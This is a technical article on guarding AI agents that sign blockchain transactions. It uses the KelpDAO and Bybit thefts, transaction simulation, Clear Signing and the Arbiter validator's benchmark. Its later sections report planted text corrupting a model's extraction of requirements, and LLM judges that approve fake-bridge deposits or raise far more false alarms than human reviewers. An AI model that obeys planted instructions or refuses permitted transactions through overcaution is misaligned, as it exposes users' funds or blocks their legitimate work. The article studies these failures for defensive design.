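rsETH is a token that stands for ether staked through a service called KelpDAO. A bridge lets holders use it on other ledgers. A contract on Ethereum locks the original tokens, and a contract on the other ledger issues the same number of copies. To move back, a holder destroys, or "burns", the copies, and the Ethereum contract releases the originals.

The Ethereum contract cannot read another ledger, so it depends on a verifier, a service that watches the other ledger and signs a statement when tokens are burned there. KelpDAO's bridge used a single verifier, run by LayerZero, the company that makes the bridge's messaging software.

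On 18 April 2026 the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, to an attacker. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) concedes that its verifier "confirmed transactions that never in fact took place". In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reports that KelpDAO agrees the verifier signed a false statement. The ledger records support this. Aave service providers' *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* found no burn on Unichain, the ledger from which the tokens had supposedly come. Unichain's counter for outgoing messages stood at 307, while Ethereum had accepted message 308.

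LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), which draws on the work of the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant and attributes the attack to North Korea, reconstructs the events:

1. On 6 March the attacker tricked a LayerZero developer into downloading malware, which collected the keys to the developer's login sessions.
2. From 30 March the attacker used these keys to enter LayerZero's systems and later altered two of its nodes. The nodes gave false answers to the verifier and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
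3. On 18 April the attacker flooded the outside node providers with traffic. The verifier's software switched to the two altered nodes, as its engineers had designed it to do when other sources failed.
4. The verifier signed a statement about a burn that had not happened, and the bridge paid out at 17:35 UTC.

Requiring several approvals adds little protection when the approvers all rely on the same data. In this attack, the verifier's contract, which requires signatures from two of three registered keys, received genuine signatures without the attacker stealing a key, because the signing servers all depended on the same false data.

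No AI model took part in the decision. An AI approver with the same data would have seen a confirmed burn, and only the size of the transfer would have given it reason for suspicion. The largest genuine transfer on this route was 1,000 rsETH, and all genuine transfers totaled 30,479 rsETH, according to *The KelpDAO rsETH bridge exploit, reproduced from onchain data* (2026) by SQD, which sells access to such data. SQD also found the real message 308, which left Unichain 12 hours and 38 minutes after the payout. It carried 0.001 rsETH, which never arrived because the attacker had already used that message number.

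The false statement also damaged services that had never consulted the verifier. The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens in Aave as collateral and borrowed against them. Aave service providers expected between $123.7 million and $230.1 million in bad debt, depending on how KelpDAO divided the loss. Aave's contracts worked as written, but the tokens they held as collateral had lost part of their backing.

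KelpDAO and LayerZero disagreed about who was responsible for using only one verifier. LayerZero at first blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice. KelpDAO answered that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active applications had the same setup. In May LayerZero admitted that it should not have let its verifier act alone for high-value transfers, as The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports. LayerZero now refuses to be the only verifier on any route.

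### Reading the state before approving

The gate should query the ledger for each balance when it makes its decision and ignore any figure in the agent's memory or summary. This takes one query per balance and usually a fraction of a second. It would have prevented the Lobstar Wilde loss if the gate had read the balance both before and after the purchase. It would not have helped KelpDAO, whose verifier queried its nodes but received false data.

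**Each reading should include its block number.** Ethereum's state can change every 12 seconds, so two queries a moment apart may describe different states. With block numbers, a program can check that the figures describe the same state, and another party can repeat the query later. Under this rule, Chaos Labs' program would have had to give a block at which the wstETH rate was 1.1919. Looking up the rate for 3 March would have returned 1.2282 and exposed the mismatch.

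Queries about old blocks require an archive node, which stores the ledger's past states and costs more to run or rent. The gate also needs a rule for how recent a block to use. A final block is several minutes old, which is recent enough for checking a burn on another ledger but too old for checking the price in a swap. Waiting for more confirmations would not have protected KelpDAO's bridge, because the altered nodes reported the fake burn as already confirmed.

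**Sources should not share a supplier.** In the KelpDAO theft, LayerZero's two altered nodes ran on separate clusters in separate regions, yet the attacker reached both through one developer's access. Two sources are independent only if no single person, company or set of credentials can change both. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, recommends authenticating data sources and cross-checking them through diverse channels. Authentication alone is not enough, since the false answers in the KelpDAO theft came from LayerZero's own nodes.

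The comparison must use the responses that the approver received. A test query from another computer would have found nothing wrong, because the altered nodes sent false data only to the verifier. LayerZero now requires agreement between internal and external sources with different hosts and locations, and it is developing alerts for when the verifier receives data that differs from what other observers receive. To do this, a builder has to pay for several subscriptions and wait for the slowest response. Requiring agreement would have stopped the KelpDAO theft, provided the software kept enforcing it when the outside sources went offline.

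**Plausibility bounds** are most useful when they don't depend on the source under suspicion. A limit of $1,000 per gift would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's transfer even with the wrong balance. On the KelpDAO route, a limit of 2,000 rsETH per transfer would have allowed transfers twice as large as the largest genuine one. An attacker could have split 116,500 rsETH into 59 smaller transfers, so the bridge would also need a daily limit. The occasional honest customer with an unusually large transfer would have to wait for somebody to review it.

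Bounds can interfere with other protections. Aave's price cap has to be below the current rate when an attacker has inflated that rate, so a rule that the cap never fall below the current rate would block that protection. Chaos Labs raises this objection to an automatic pause on liquidations whenever the accepted rate drops abnormally. It accepts, however, a check on each update before sending it, which would have stopped the faulty one. During such an attack, that check may reject a good update, but the old cap then stays in force.

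Bounds also need maintenance. In a separate proposal, LlamaRisk warns that outdated stored rates and generous growth allowances have left Aave's caps too far above the true rates. An attacker could then inflate a token's price considerably before reaching the cap.

A verifier could require matching answers from at least one internal and one external source, and sign nothing if the answers conflict or either source is missing. Services that have to stay online normally switch to a backup instead, and the KelpDAO attacker exploited this. Based on the times LayerZero has published, the flood of traffic lasted between 80 minutes and a little over two hours, so refusing to sign would have delayed the bridge's users for about that long.

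However, anyone who can knock a data provider offline can halt the service. For a payment or a bridge transfer, a delay usually does less harm than acting on weak evidence. But if a lending service stops liquidations during a price crash, bad loans may grow worse, so its designers have to decide beforehand which actions may continue on weaker evidence.

For the swap of 1,500 USDC, the checks could look like this, with thresholds chosen as examples:

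| Reading | Sources | Refuse if |
|---|---|---|
| Latest block | Two nodes from different companies | The newest block they share is more than a minute old |
| USDC in the user's account | Both nodes, at that block | The answers differ or show less than 1,500 USDC |
| Ether available for the fee | Both nodes, at that block | The answers differ or show less than 0.002 ether |
| Payout for 1,500 USDC | The exchange contract, at that block | It is below the minimum in the mandate |
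| Market price of WETH | An oracle that does not take its price from this exchange | It differs from the exchange's price by more than 2%, or its last update is overdue |

The 2% margin leaves room for the exchange's fee and the oracle's normal lag. A tighter margin would catch smaller manipulations but reject more legitimate trades. If a check fails, the gate can repeat all the readings once at a newer block, since a node may have been late. If it fails again, the gate should stop and show the user the conflicting figures. It should not average them, because if one node reports 1,500 USDC and the other reports none, the account almost certainly does not hold 750.

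## Working out what the transaction will do

The readings in the last table show that the user holds 1,500 USDC and that the exchange currently pays enough for them, but not what the agent's transaction would do with the money. To find out, the gate decodes the transaction's data, runs the transaction on a copy of the state, and lists everything that changed.

### Decoding the data

The data field is a sequence of unlabeled bytes. The usual encoding is "not self describing", according to Solidity's *Contract ABI Specification*, so a decoder needs a schema that lists the contract's functions and their argument types.

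A simple token payment calls a function with the signature transfer(address,uint256), which takes a recipient and a whole number. The first four bytes of the signature's hash, 0xa9059cbb, are the function's selector. When a decoder finds the selector at the start of the data, it reads the next 32 bytes as the recipient and the 32 after that as the amount.

The selector alone is weak evidence. Only about 4.3 billion selectors exist, so an attacker can search for a harmless-sounding name that shares one with a dangerous function. An attacker can also publish a misleading schema for a malicious contract, as the research firm Four Pillars points out. It is safer to take the schema from source code that an independent service has matched with the code on the ledger. Sourcify's *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum* says the service has collected over 28 million such contracts. Even in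 matched source code, the contract's author chose the names, so a function called "claimReward" can take the caller's tokens.

Decoding the swap yields 1,500,000,000 and 480,000,000,000,000,000, which the gate converts to 1,500 USDC and 0.48 WETH using each token's decimals. A decoder that applied 18 decimals to both would display the payment as 0.0000000015 USDC. Since a fake token's contract can return any name and any number of decimals, the gate should look these up by contract address in a trusted list.

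### Running it on a copy

Decoding shows what the agent asked the exchange contract to do, but not which other contracts the exchange contract will call or what they will change. A node can determine this by running the transaction without adding it to the ledger. Ethereum's *eth_simulateV1* documents a standard request for such simulations, which runs several calls in a row, each on the state left by the previous one. The swap needs this sequential simulation because it usually takes two transactions. The first, an approval, permits the exchange contract to take USDC from the user's account, and the second makes the trade, which would fail without the approval.

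By default, the standard request skips some of the ledger's validity checks and leaves plain ether transfers out of the logs, which are the events that contracts report as they run. A simulated swap can therefore succeed for an account that cannot afford the fee, and a gate that reads only the logs can miss ether leaving the account. Tenderly's *eth_simulateV1*, the documentation of a commercial simulator, states that its version of the request cannot turn on the skipped checks or the logging of ether transfers.

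Logs also contain only what a contract's author chose to report. A more reliable method compares the stored data of every account that the transaction touched, before and after, and translates the differences. For the approval and the swap together, the list might read:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's USDC | 1,500 | 0 |
| User's WETH | 0 | 0.505 |
| User's ether | 0.010 | 0.009 |
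| USDC that the exchange contract may take from the user | 0 | Unlimited |
| Who controls the user's account | The user | The user |
| Code behind the exchange contract | Current version | Current version |

If the software finds a change that it cannot translate, it should list it as unexplained, and the gate should stop.

### The permission left behind

The balances in this table match the swap that the user asked for, but the agent has also approved the exchange contract to spend 2^256 − 1 units of USDC, the largest number that fits in the field. The swap needed only 1,500,000,000 units, or 1,500 USDC. The permission does no harm while the account holds no USDC. If the user receives 4,000 USDC next month, the exchange contract could take them, and so could anyone who finds a flaw in that contract or gains the power to replace its code. An approval for exactly 1,500 USDC would have dropped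 to zero when the swap used it.

Unlimited approvals are common because they save the user a transaction and a fee on every later swap, so an agent that requests one is not necessarily under attack. Galaxy recommends that agents treat the amount, spender and duration of an approval as part of their security policy. For a single swap, the simplest policy is to approve the exact amount.

Some tokens also accept a "permit", a signed message that grants a spending permission without a transaction from the owner. Thieves disguise permits as login requests. The security firm Scam Sniffer, as cited by Four Pillars, counted about $83.85 million in phishing losses from 106,106 victims in 2025. Permits accounted for 38% of the losses in the 11 cases above $1 million. A gate that simulates transactions but lets the agent sign any message would miss permits, so it also has to decode messages and list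 the permissions they grant.

### A price that moves before execution

A simulation describes one state, and the transaction will usually run on a later one. A simple exchange contract illustrates the difference. It charges no fee and holds a pool of 3,000,000 USDC and 1,010 WETH. Anyone may trade with it as long as the product of the two balances stays the same, which leads to this formula:

*payout = WETH in the pool × USDC paid in ÷ (USDC in the pool + USDC paid in)*

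*1,010 × 1,500 ÷ 3,001,500 = 0.5047 WETH*

The simulation therefore reports about 0.505 WETH, which satisfies the user. Now suppose that another trader's purchase with 60,000 USDC reaches the pool first. The pool then holds 3,060,000 USDC, and the constant product leaves it with 990.196 WETH. The user's swap comes next:

*990.196 × 1,500 ÷ 3,061,500 = 0.4852 WETH*

The contract accepts the payout of 0.485 WETH because it exceeds the encoded minimum of 0.48. The user wanted at least 0.50, so they are short by about 0.015 WETH, or 45 USDC at the limit price. An earlier purchase of about 14,200 USDC pushes the payout below 0.50, and one of about 76,400 USDC pushes it below 0.48 and cancels the swap. The agent's mistake matters whenever the earlier purchase is between those two sizes. A condition on the end state, enforced at execution, would block the 0.485 result.

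The other trader may have planned to profit from the user's swap. After that swap, selling the same WETH back to the pool returns about 60,058 USDC, a profit of 58 USDC at the user's expense. A fee of 0.1% per trade would cost the trader about 120 USDC, more than the profit, so in most real pools nobody would attack a swap this small with so much money. The user would lose just as much if the other trader's purchase were unrelated to the swap.

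*WalletProbe* (2025) examined the ten browser wallets and security extensions that offered simulations, including MetaMask and Coinbase's wallet. In all ten, an earlier transaction in the same block could make the simulated result wrong, because each tool simulated the user's transaction by itself. An attacker can exploit this by using a contract that sends the user ether in the simulation, then changing its settings just before the user signs.

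*EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) reran real transactions on states up to 20 blocks old and recorded how much computation they needed. The largest share of transactions whose computation varied came from financial contracts and from trades that profit from the order of other people's transactions. Transactions on Base varied more than those on Ethereum, although faster blocks and different fees may explain part of the gap. The study probably understates how much the results of swaps vary, because a swap can pay out less while needing the same amount of computation.

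Simulating again just before signing shortens the delay but cannot remove it. *OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes a more ambitious method, in which software collects the pending transactions, sorts them by fee, and assembles a predicted next block. The software then runs the user's transaction in several randomized versions of that block and warns the user if too many runs fail.

This method could include the 60,000 USDC purchase if it were already pending. But a run that pays 0.485 WETH counts as a success because the contract does not cancel the trade, so a builder using the method should record the lowest payout across the runs as well as the success rate. The prediction also omits transactions that nobody has sent yet, including those that traders will send once they notice the user's swap.

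### The Bybit theft

The same comparison of effects can protect human approvers, and its absence contributed to the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. Bybit, an exchange, kept part of its customers' ether in a "cold" wallet, a contract that released funds only after several people had signed on hardware devices. On 21 February 2025, its staff began a routine transfer to a "hot" wallet for daily use. Bybit (2025) announced that day that an attacker had altered the contract's logic, masked the signing interface, and taken over 400,000 ether and staked ether worth more than $1.5 billion.

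The transaction in the Bybit hack had valid signatures from three of the six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). A signer who checked the address on the screen would have found it correct. Bybit's first post, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), describes the interface as "displaying the correct address while altering the underlying smart contract logic".

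The interface belonged to Safe{Wallet}, a third-party product. The wallet team found that the attackers had compromised a developer's machine and used it to propose a disguised transaction (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). External researchers found no flaw in Safe's contracts or in the source code of its interface. On 27 February, Bybit (2025) announced that investigators had found no sign of a break-in at the company. The FBI (2025) held North Korea responsible for the $1.5 billion theft.

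A contract's logic can change while its address stays the same. Many contracts are proxies, short programs that pass every call on to a second contract whose address they store, so replacing the stored address replaces the logic. A complete list of the Bybit transaction's effects would have shown this change. A list of balance changes alone would have shown no theft, because the attacker first gained control and then moved the money. The transfer that the signers expected would also have been missing from that list, but only an attentive reader would have noticed.

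The list is useful only if it describes the bytes that people then sign. Developers at Radiant Capital, a lending service, checked a transaction in Tenderly's simulator and in Safe's interface, and both showed what they expected. According to Four Pillars, malware on a developer's computer then sent the hardware device a different transaction, which gave the attacker control of Radiant's lending pools. The device could not display the transaction's contents in readable form, so the developers signed it without noticing the switch.

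A gate can prevent this substitution by hashing the bytes it simulated and having the signing device refuse to sign anything with a different hash. The hash must reach the device without passing through the computer where the agent or employee prepared the transaction, because malware there could replace both the transaction and its hash.

### Readable signing

On 12 May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation and a group of wallet makers and security firms launched Clear Signing, a set of standards meant to end blind signing. In *Clear Signing*, Bruikman (2026) cites the Bybit theft as one of the reasons.

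*ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines the format of a descriptor, a file that describes a contract's functions for wallets. A descriptor lists the addresses it applies to and gives a label and a display format for the arguments. The wallet has to confirm that the transaction goes to one of those addresses. It then matches the selector, decodes the arguments and fills in the text. For the agent's transaction, the user could see "Swap 1,500 USDC for at least 0.48 WETH".

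This reveals the faulty minimum, which a simulated payout of 0.505 WETH hides. The user still has to remember asking for 0.50.

Descriptors can also flag large spending permissions by displaying "Unlimited" when the amount exceeds a chosen threshold. In one of the standard's examples the threshold is 2^255 units, so the wallet would show a permission for a trillion USDC as a long number instead. An automated gate should compare the permission with the 1,500 USDC that the swap needs rather than search for the word "Unlimited".

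Anyone can submit a descriptor to the public registry, and errors are easy to make. One example in the standard lists DAI, a dollar token, with 6 decimals, although its contract uses 18. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* stresses that a descriptor's being in the registry does not mean it is safe. Auditors can sign statements, called attestations, that a descriptor matches its contract, and each wallet's developers decide which auditors to trust.

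Auditors can withdraw an attestation, but the standard's contributors disagree about what should happen next. In *EIP-7730*, a forum discussion of the proposal, one argues that a wallet can simply stop using the descriptor. Another wants a separate status for descriptors that turned out to be malicious. A separate status seems better for an automated gate, which should treat a contract that nobody has reviewed differently from one that reviewers have rejected.

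Even an accurate descriptor can omit something important, because its author may mark an argument as hidden. Castillo and colleagues describe a function that receives a permit and a swap, and whose descriptor displays the swap but excludes the permit. The user signs the permit separately and may see its amount then, but the final screen does not show both. If a transaction contains a second call that has no descriptor, the wallet may display only a hash for it, and the user is again signing the most important part blind.

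Names from outside sources can also mislead users. If a token's name contains "to vitalik.eth", a sentence about sending that token can appear to name the wrong recipient. Under the standard, wallets should therefore show the individual fields alongside the sentence, or at least make them easy to open.

Coverage was small at launch. Four Pillars counted 346 descriptors from 44 protocols on 7 May 2026. The protocols included heavily used services such as Uniswap and Aave, so the descriptors probably cover a larger share of transactions than of contracts. Sourcify estimates that the format could handle "maybe 99%" of cases, but somebody has to write and maintain each descriptor.

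Four Pillars thinks Clear Signing could have prevented the Bybit hack if the hardware devices had displayed the change to the contract's logic on their own screens and the signers had read it. On a compromised computer, malware can show false text even when the descriptor is correct. The standard therefore adds the most protection when a separate device decodes the transaction.

The same descriptors can supply labelled data to AI agents, which have no use for a screen. Some developers instead have a language model write the explanation. *ChainClaw* (2026), a framework for agents that act on ledgers, combines a simulation with rules and a model's assessment of risk, then shows the user a plain-language preview of what the operation will do, its expected output and its estimated fee. Such a preview could leave out the encoded minimum or a spending permission, so ordinary code should produce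 the full list of effects, and the model's summary can accompany it.

### Effects that a simulation cannot show

Some contracts work properly on the day of the simulation but not afterwards. For example, a contract can check the date and refuse withdrawals from Friday on. The standard request accepts substitute values for the block's data, so a gate can repeat the simulation with a later date. This can reveal the effects of rules already in the code, but not of a decision the contract's owner has yet to make.

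Galaxy mentions an agent that reportedly deposited funds in a honeypot, a contract designed to accept money and keep it. A simulated deposit into such a contract can look normal. Simulating a deposit followed by a withdrawal exposes the simplest honeypots, in which nobody can ever withdraw. For other honeypots, the gate must check who can replace the contract's code or change its settings, and whether a timelock (a compulsory delay before such changes take effect) gives users time to withdraw first.

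A simulation also covers only one ledger. When a user moves tokens over a bridge, a simulation on the first ledger shows the tokens disappearing and a message being sent. Whether the tokens are released on the second ledger depends on the bridge's verifiers and on state that the first simulation does not include. A simulation on Unichain would have reported success for the genuine rsETH transfer that never arrived after the KelpDAO theft. The gate can run a second simulation on the receiving ledger, but it has to assume that the message arrives.

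The list of effects should give amounts in tokens, and any dollar value should come from a simulated sale, because the current price can overstate what a large amount would sell for. Suppose an agent is about to receive 1,010 WETH and values them at the example pool's price of about 2,970 USDC each, or 3,000,000 USDC in total. If that pool were the only market, selling all of them would double its WETH and halve its USDC, so the agent would receive only 1,500,000 USDC.

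A loan that is safe when the transaction executes can become unsafe later. A simulation might show that borrowing leaves the account with an acceptable health factor of 1.02, but a 2% fall in the price of the collateral would lower it to 0.9996 and let anyone liquidate the loan. The gate can lower the price in the copied state to test whether the loan would survive a fall of 10% or 20%, but the principal has to decide how large a fall the account should withstand.

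## Comparing the transaction with the request

The gate now has a signed record of the request, recent readings of the state and a list of the transaction's effects. It still has to check whether the transaction does what the user asked. Ordinary code can do this with fixed rules, a language model can compare the request with the effects, or a validator can combine both methods.

### Fixed rules

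A rule compares predefined values. For the swap, it refuses the transaction because the encoded minimum of 0.48 WETH is below the 0.50 WETH in the mandate. The check gives the same result every time, usually in less than a millisecond, and text planted on a web page does not change it. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes building such rules into the wallet contract, which would release a payment only if the item, quantity, price, seller and date fit the user's signed mandate. The paper supports the design with a security argument but reports no error rates.

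Without such rules, many wrong actions produce no warning. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a low-cost agent changed bookings and other records, and 78% of its failures produced no error message. The software accepted any well-formed change, even if written policy prohibited it.

A rule can also compare the wrong things. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who lets an agent pay a coffee merchant at most 25 USDC by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a spending permit with the merchant's address, 25 USDC and Friday's date. Every field matches the request, but Friday is only the last day for submitting the permit. Once somebody submits it, the permission has no end date, and whoever holds the merchant's key can send the 25 USDC to any address months later.

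You et al. generated 2,130 signed objects of this and similar kinds, ran attacks on them, and found at least one transfer that broke the buyer's terms in 1,680 cases. A check of fields and expiry dates, combined with a list of allowed addresses, missed 265 of these, and a simulation of the intended payment missed 840. Their checker, Closure, uses the code of the contracts involved to work out every transfer that a signature could lead to, and refuses unless all of them fit the mandate. It refused all 1,680 and accepted the other 450. The same team wrote the checker and the attacks, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Closure would stop attacks they did not think of. The simpler checks failed because they compared the mandate with the displayed fields instead of with everything the signature permits.

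Slippage limits have a similar gap. In the example pool of 3,000,000 USDC and 1,010 WETH, an order spending 600,000 USDC would receive 168.33 WETH. The order drives up the price, so the WETH is worth only 500,000 USDC at the pool's starting price. A 0.5% slippage limit calculated from the quote sets the minimum at 167.49 WETH, so the trade passes even though the user loses 100,000 USDC. A separate limit on price impact would stop it.

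In *DeFiFlowBench*, Kumar, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that models often leave that limit out. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 mini turn 75 written requests into trading workflows. With ordinary prompts, each combination of model and prompt style produced 14 to 19 trades with a price impact above 5%. When fixed code added the missing limits, no such trades went through. But the code kept any limit a model had already set, and in a separate test some of those limits were too loose to stop a bad trade.

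Other requests don't state the values a rule would need to compare with the transaction. A treasurer might write "sell just enough WETH to cover tonight's repayment". Code can enforce an amount, but somebody first has to work out which repayment the treasurer means and how much it is.

### A language model as judge

A model can read the treasurer's sentence, find the 800 USDC repayment among the company's loans, and flag a sale that would bring in only 500. It can also flag a transaction that breaks no rule.

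Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge on 120 scripted scenarios. The model received the user's task and the decoded calls, then output "allow" or "deny". It denied 35 of the 60 harmful scenarios and allowed 51 of the 60 harmless ones.

The model made different mistakes from the rules. In five scenarios, a large swap had a minimum payout of zero, which another trader then exploited. The model refused all five swaps before the other trader acted, while a list of allowed contracts and a simulation-based check passed them all. It also refused five harmless swaps with a zero minimum, which seems reasonably cautious. But it approved all five deposits into a fake bridge, because the calls looked just like deposits into a real one. It also approved two of five payments that went to an attacker instead of the company named on the invoice. A list of allowed recipients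 stopped all of these payments.

Ghosh then gave the model the simulated effects as well. It now passed 59 of the 60 harmless scenarios and caught all five swaps on a fake exchange, up from one. It still stopped 35 harmful scenarios in total, partly because it refused none of the five involving an exchange whose owner replaced the code after the simulation. It had refused three of those without the simulation. A builder who shows a judge a simulation should therefore also show who can change the contract before the transaction executes. Ghosh submitted the scenarios in batches of about 48, so the results might differ if the model judged them one at a time.

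Other judges err towards refusal. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model's verdicts with the consensus of human reviewers on 207 cases in which agents had written policies to follow. The model flagged 77% of the cases as violations, while the reviewers flagged 20%. The model raised 121 false alarms and missed 4 violations. Because judges can err in either direction, a builder has to test the particular model and prompt on labelled cases from the intended use.

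A judge also reads text that an attacker may have written. The signing system in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) passes its judge only the user's request, the planned action and a set of warning flags, all as structured fields. This keeps out planted paragraphs, but the judge may still miss a deceptive value inside a legitimate field, such as a fake company name.

### Code and a model on the same decisions

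Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, compared checks by ordinary code with checks by a model. A model turned each request into a list of requirements, other models made a decision, and then both the code and a model checked that decision against the list. Of 61 decisions that broke the original request, the code flagged 48 and the model 36. On 28 correct decisions, the code's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points lower than the model's.

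The test used Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that suit code because they consist of choosing whole-number settings. A frontier model would probably narrow the gap. More importantly, when Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list of requirements, the system carried out no decision that broke the request. The errors the code still missed therefore came from extraction, the step in which a model turns the user's words into values.

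An attacker can plant text in the material that the extracting model reads, so that the code works correctly but checks against a corrupted list. One planted line raised the share of runs ending in a violation from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Gemma-4-12b.

### Arbiter

Arbiter, the validator that Yao and colleagues built, combines rules with model checks. Vyas Krishnan, one of Yao's co-authors, is chief executive of Nava, the start-up behind Arbiter. Kubinec (2026) reports in *Nava raises $8.3 million in seed funding* that Nava holds users' funds in escrow until a proposed transaction passes such a check.

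Arbiter covers three services: Compound, which offers loans, and the exchanges Uniswap and CoW Protocol. It works as follows:

1. It extracts the action, tokens, amounts, fees, deadline and other terms from the request and from the proposed transaction. The transaction arrives as labelled fields, so another program must already have decoded the bytes.
2. It identifies the service and loads the matching graph, a set of checks with arrows showing which must finish before others begin. Uniswap's graph has 13 rule checks and 4 model checks, Compound's has 14 and 5, and CoW's has 16 and 4.
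3. It runs the checks that depend on no others, all at once. Most are rules, for example on the type of operation, the format and sanctioned addresses. One uses a model to look for manipulative wording in the request.
4. It compares tokens, amounts, fees and deadlines by rule. Model checks then compare the request and the transaction as a whole, using the results of the rules.
5. It accepts or rejects the transaction and lists each failed check with a short reason. If a check marked as critical fails at any point, Arbiter rejects the transaction at once and skips the rest.

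This order saves time because an obviously wrong transaction needs few model calls. It also prevents a model's favourable assessment from outweighing a wrong token address.

In its full form, the swap request also asks for execution today and a gas price below 20 gwei, where gas is the unit of computation that fees pay for and a gwei is a billionth of an ether. If everything except the minimum is correct, the main checks would go like this:

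| Check | Type | Request | Transaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Rule | Swap | Swap | Pass |
| Sanctioned addresses and fake tokens | Rule | – | None | Pass |
| Manipulative wording | Model | None | – | Pass |
| Tokens | Rule | USDC to WETH | Both addresses correct | Pass |
| Deadline | Rule | Today | In 30 minutes | Pass |
| Amounts | Rule | Pay 1,500 USDC, receive at least 0.50 WETH | Pay 1,500 USDC, receive at least 0.48 WETH | Fail (critical) |
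| Slippage | Rule | At most 0.5% | – | Skipped |
| Overall match | Model | – | – | Skipped |

Comparing two numbers catches the mistake, and the model never has to judge the overall match. The amount check could still miss it if the tolerance is too wide: 0.48 is 4% below 0.50, so a tolerance of 5% would let the error through. Extraction could also miss the minimum, which would leave the rule with nothing to compare, and only the later model checks might catch the error. If a signed mandate already contains the minimum, the gate should use that number instead of extracting it.

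### The benchmark

Yao and colleagues tested Arbiter on their benchmark, INTENT-TX-18K. They began with 6,000 real Ethereum transactions from June 2025, 2,000 for each service. A language model wrote a matching request for each transaction, copying the amounts and token names exactly. A second pass rewrote some requests in styles such as a cautious beginner's or a professional trader's. They then created faulty versions, usually by changing one property at a time. After a model and human annotators removed unclear cases, 18,000 remained, of which 4,500 were sound.

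The 13,500 bad cases contain four kinds of planted fault. In an intent fault, the transaction doesn't match the request, for example because it buys a different token. Technical faults include wrong decimals and expired deadlines. Adversarial faults imitate an attacker's tricks, and legal faults involve sanctioned addresses or illegitimate tokens.

All the language-model methods in the comparison used GPT-4o. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

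| Method | Compound | CoW | Uniswap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 97.38 | 96.20 | 99.85 |
| Rules alone | 44.13 | 83.15 | 66.08 |
| One GPT-4o prompt | 64.27 | 61.45 | 69.15 |
| Majority of five GPT-4o answers | 69.73 | 61.70 | 70.07 |
| Five GPT-4o steps in sequence | 61.66 | 60.10 | 72.53 |

Three-quarters of the benchmark's cases are bad, so a program that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. None of the methods that relied on GPT-4o alone reached that figure. The shortfall is due equally to GPT-4o and to the use of accuracy as the measure, which gives a high score to a program that is useless because it rejects everything.

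The combination did better because each method was stronger on a different type of fault. On Uniswap, a single GPT-4o prompt caught every intent fault but only 29.7% of the technical ones. Rules alone caught 48.2% of the intent faults and 73.8% of the technical ones.

Step-by-step prompting did not fix GPT-4o's technical weakness. The model summarised the request, then checked whether the transaction was technically valid, legal and consistent with the request, and whether any wording was manipulative. Each step received the summaries of the earlier ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the poor result to early mistakes, such as a misread decimal, that later steps built on. The method caught 49.4% of the intent faults and 35.5% of the adversarial ones on CoW.

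### Why voting helped little

If each of five answers is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)²

With GPT-4o's single-prompt accuracy, this gives 75.3% for Compound and 82.5% for Uniswap. The real votes reached only 69.7% and 70.1%.

The answers were not independent, because one model read the same material five times. If GPT-4o doesn't know that USDC has 6 decimals, it will probably make the same mistake in most of its answers. Voting corrects occasional slips, but it makes the result worse on cases the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the formula gives a majority of five a 16% chance of being right. Different models can also share mistakes, so a gate with several AI approvers may have the same problem.

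On Uniswap, voting raised the share of technical faults caught from 29.7% to 41.6%, but it also increased the time per case from 2.5 to 13.9 seconds. A table of token decimals would have addressed part of the problem with almost no overhead.

The CoW result for voting deserves little weight because it seems to come from a small sample. All its published percentages are consistent with 29 correct verdicts in 47 cases, whereas the other methods' CoW figures are consistent with about 2,000 cases. With 47 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from the high 40s to the mid-70s percent.

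### How much the scores prove

The benchmark makes extraction unusually easy because a model wrote the requests from the transactions, so every request states the transaction's terms and exact amounts. Real users leave out terms and give vague amounts, such as "about half my USDC". Yao and colleagues rewrote 500 Compound requests as short commands, long explanations, bulleted lists and a mixture of Chinese and English. Accuracy ranged from 91% for the lists to 97% for the short commands. These versions kept the numbers and token names, so they tested different writing styles but not vague requests.

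Most bad cases have a single altered field, but an agent that misunderstands a request may get several fields wrong in a consistent way, for instance by preparing a sensible loan when the user wanted a sale. The same team chose the fault types and designed the checks, and the two largely match, so high scores are weak evidence that the checks would catch faults the team did not expect.

Some of Arbiter's lead over rules alone may come from extracting details from the requests better, rather than from better judgment. The rules-only method read the requests with a simple parser that used no language model, and it accepted only 51.2% of the sound CoW orders.

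Some benchmark labels don't reflect whether the transaction matches the request. In one published example, the user asks to repay exactly 6.287122 USDC, send the transaction through a private channel and skip slippage checks. The transaction repays that amount to the right contract, within the user's fee limit. The benchmark counts rejection as correct because the wording suggests a trader trying to profit at others' expense. But honest users also choose private channels, to hide their orders from traders who might exploit them. A company may want to reject such requests, but it should count those refusals separately from mismatches.

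Experts also have to build a graph by hand for each service, which takes weeks. Nava's *The Arbiter*, the documentation of the commercial version, lists 18 rule checks and 5 model checks. It also describes a small model, then in deployment, that would compose graphs for new services automatically, but it gives no error rates for those graphs.

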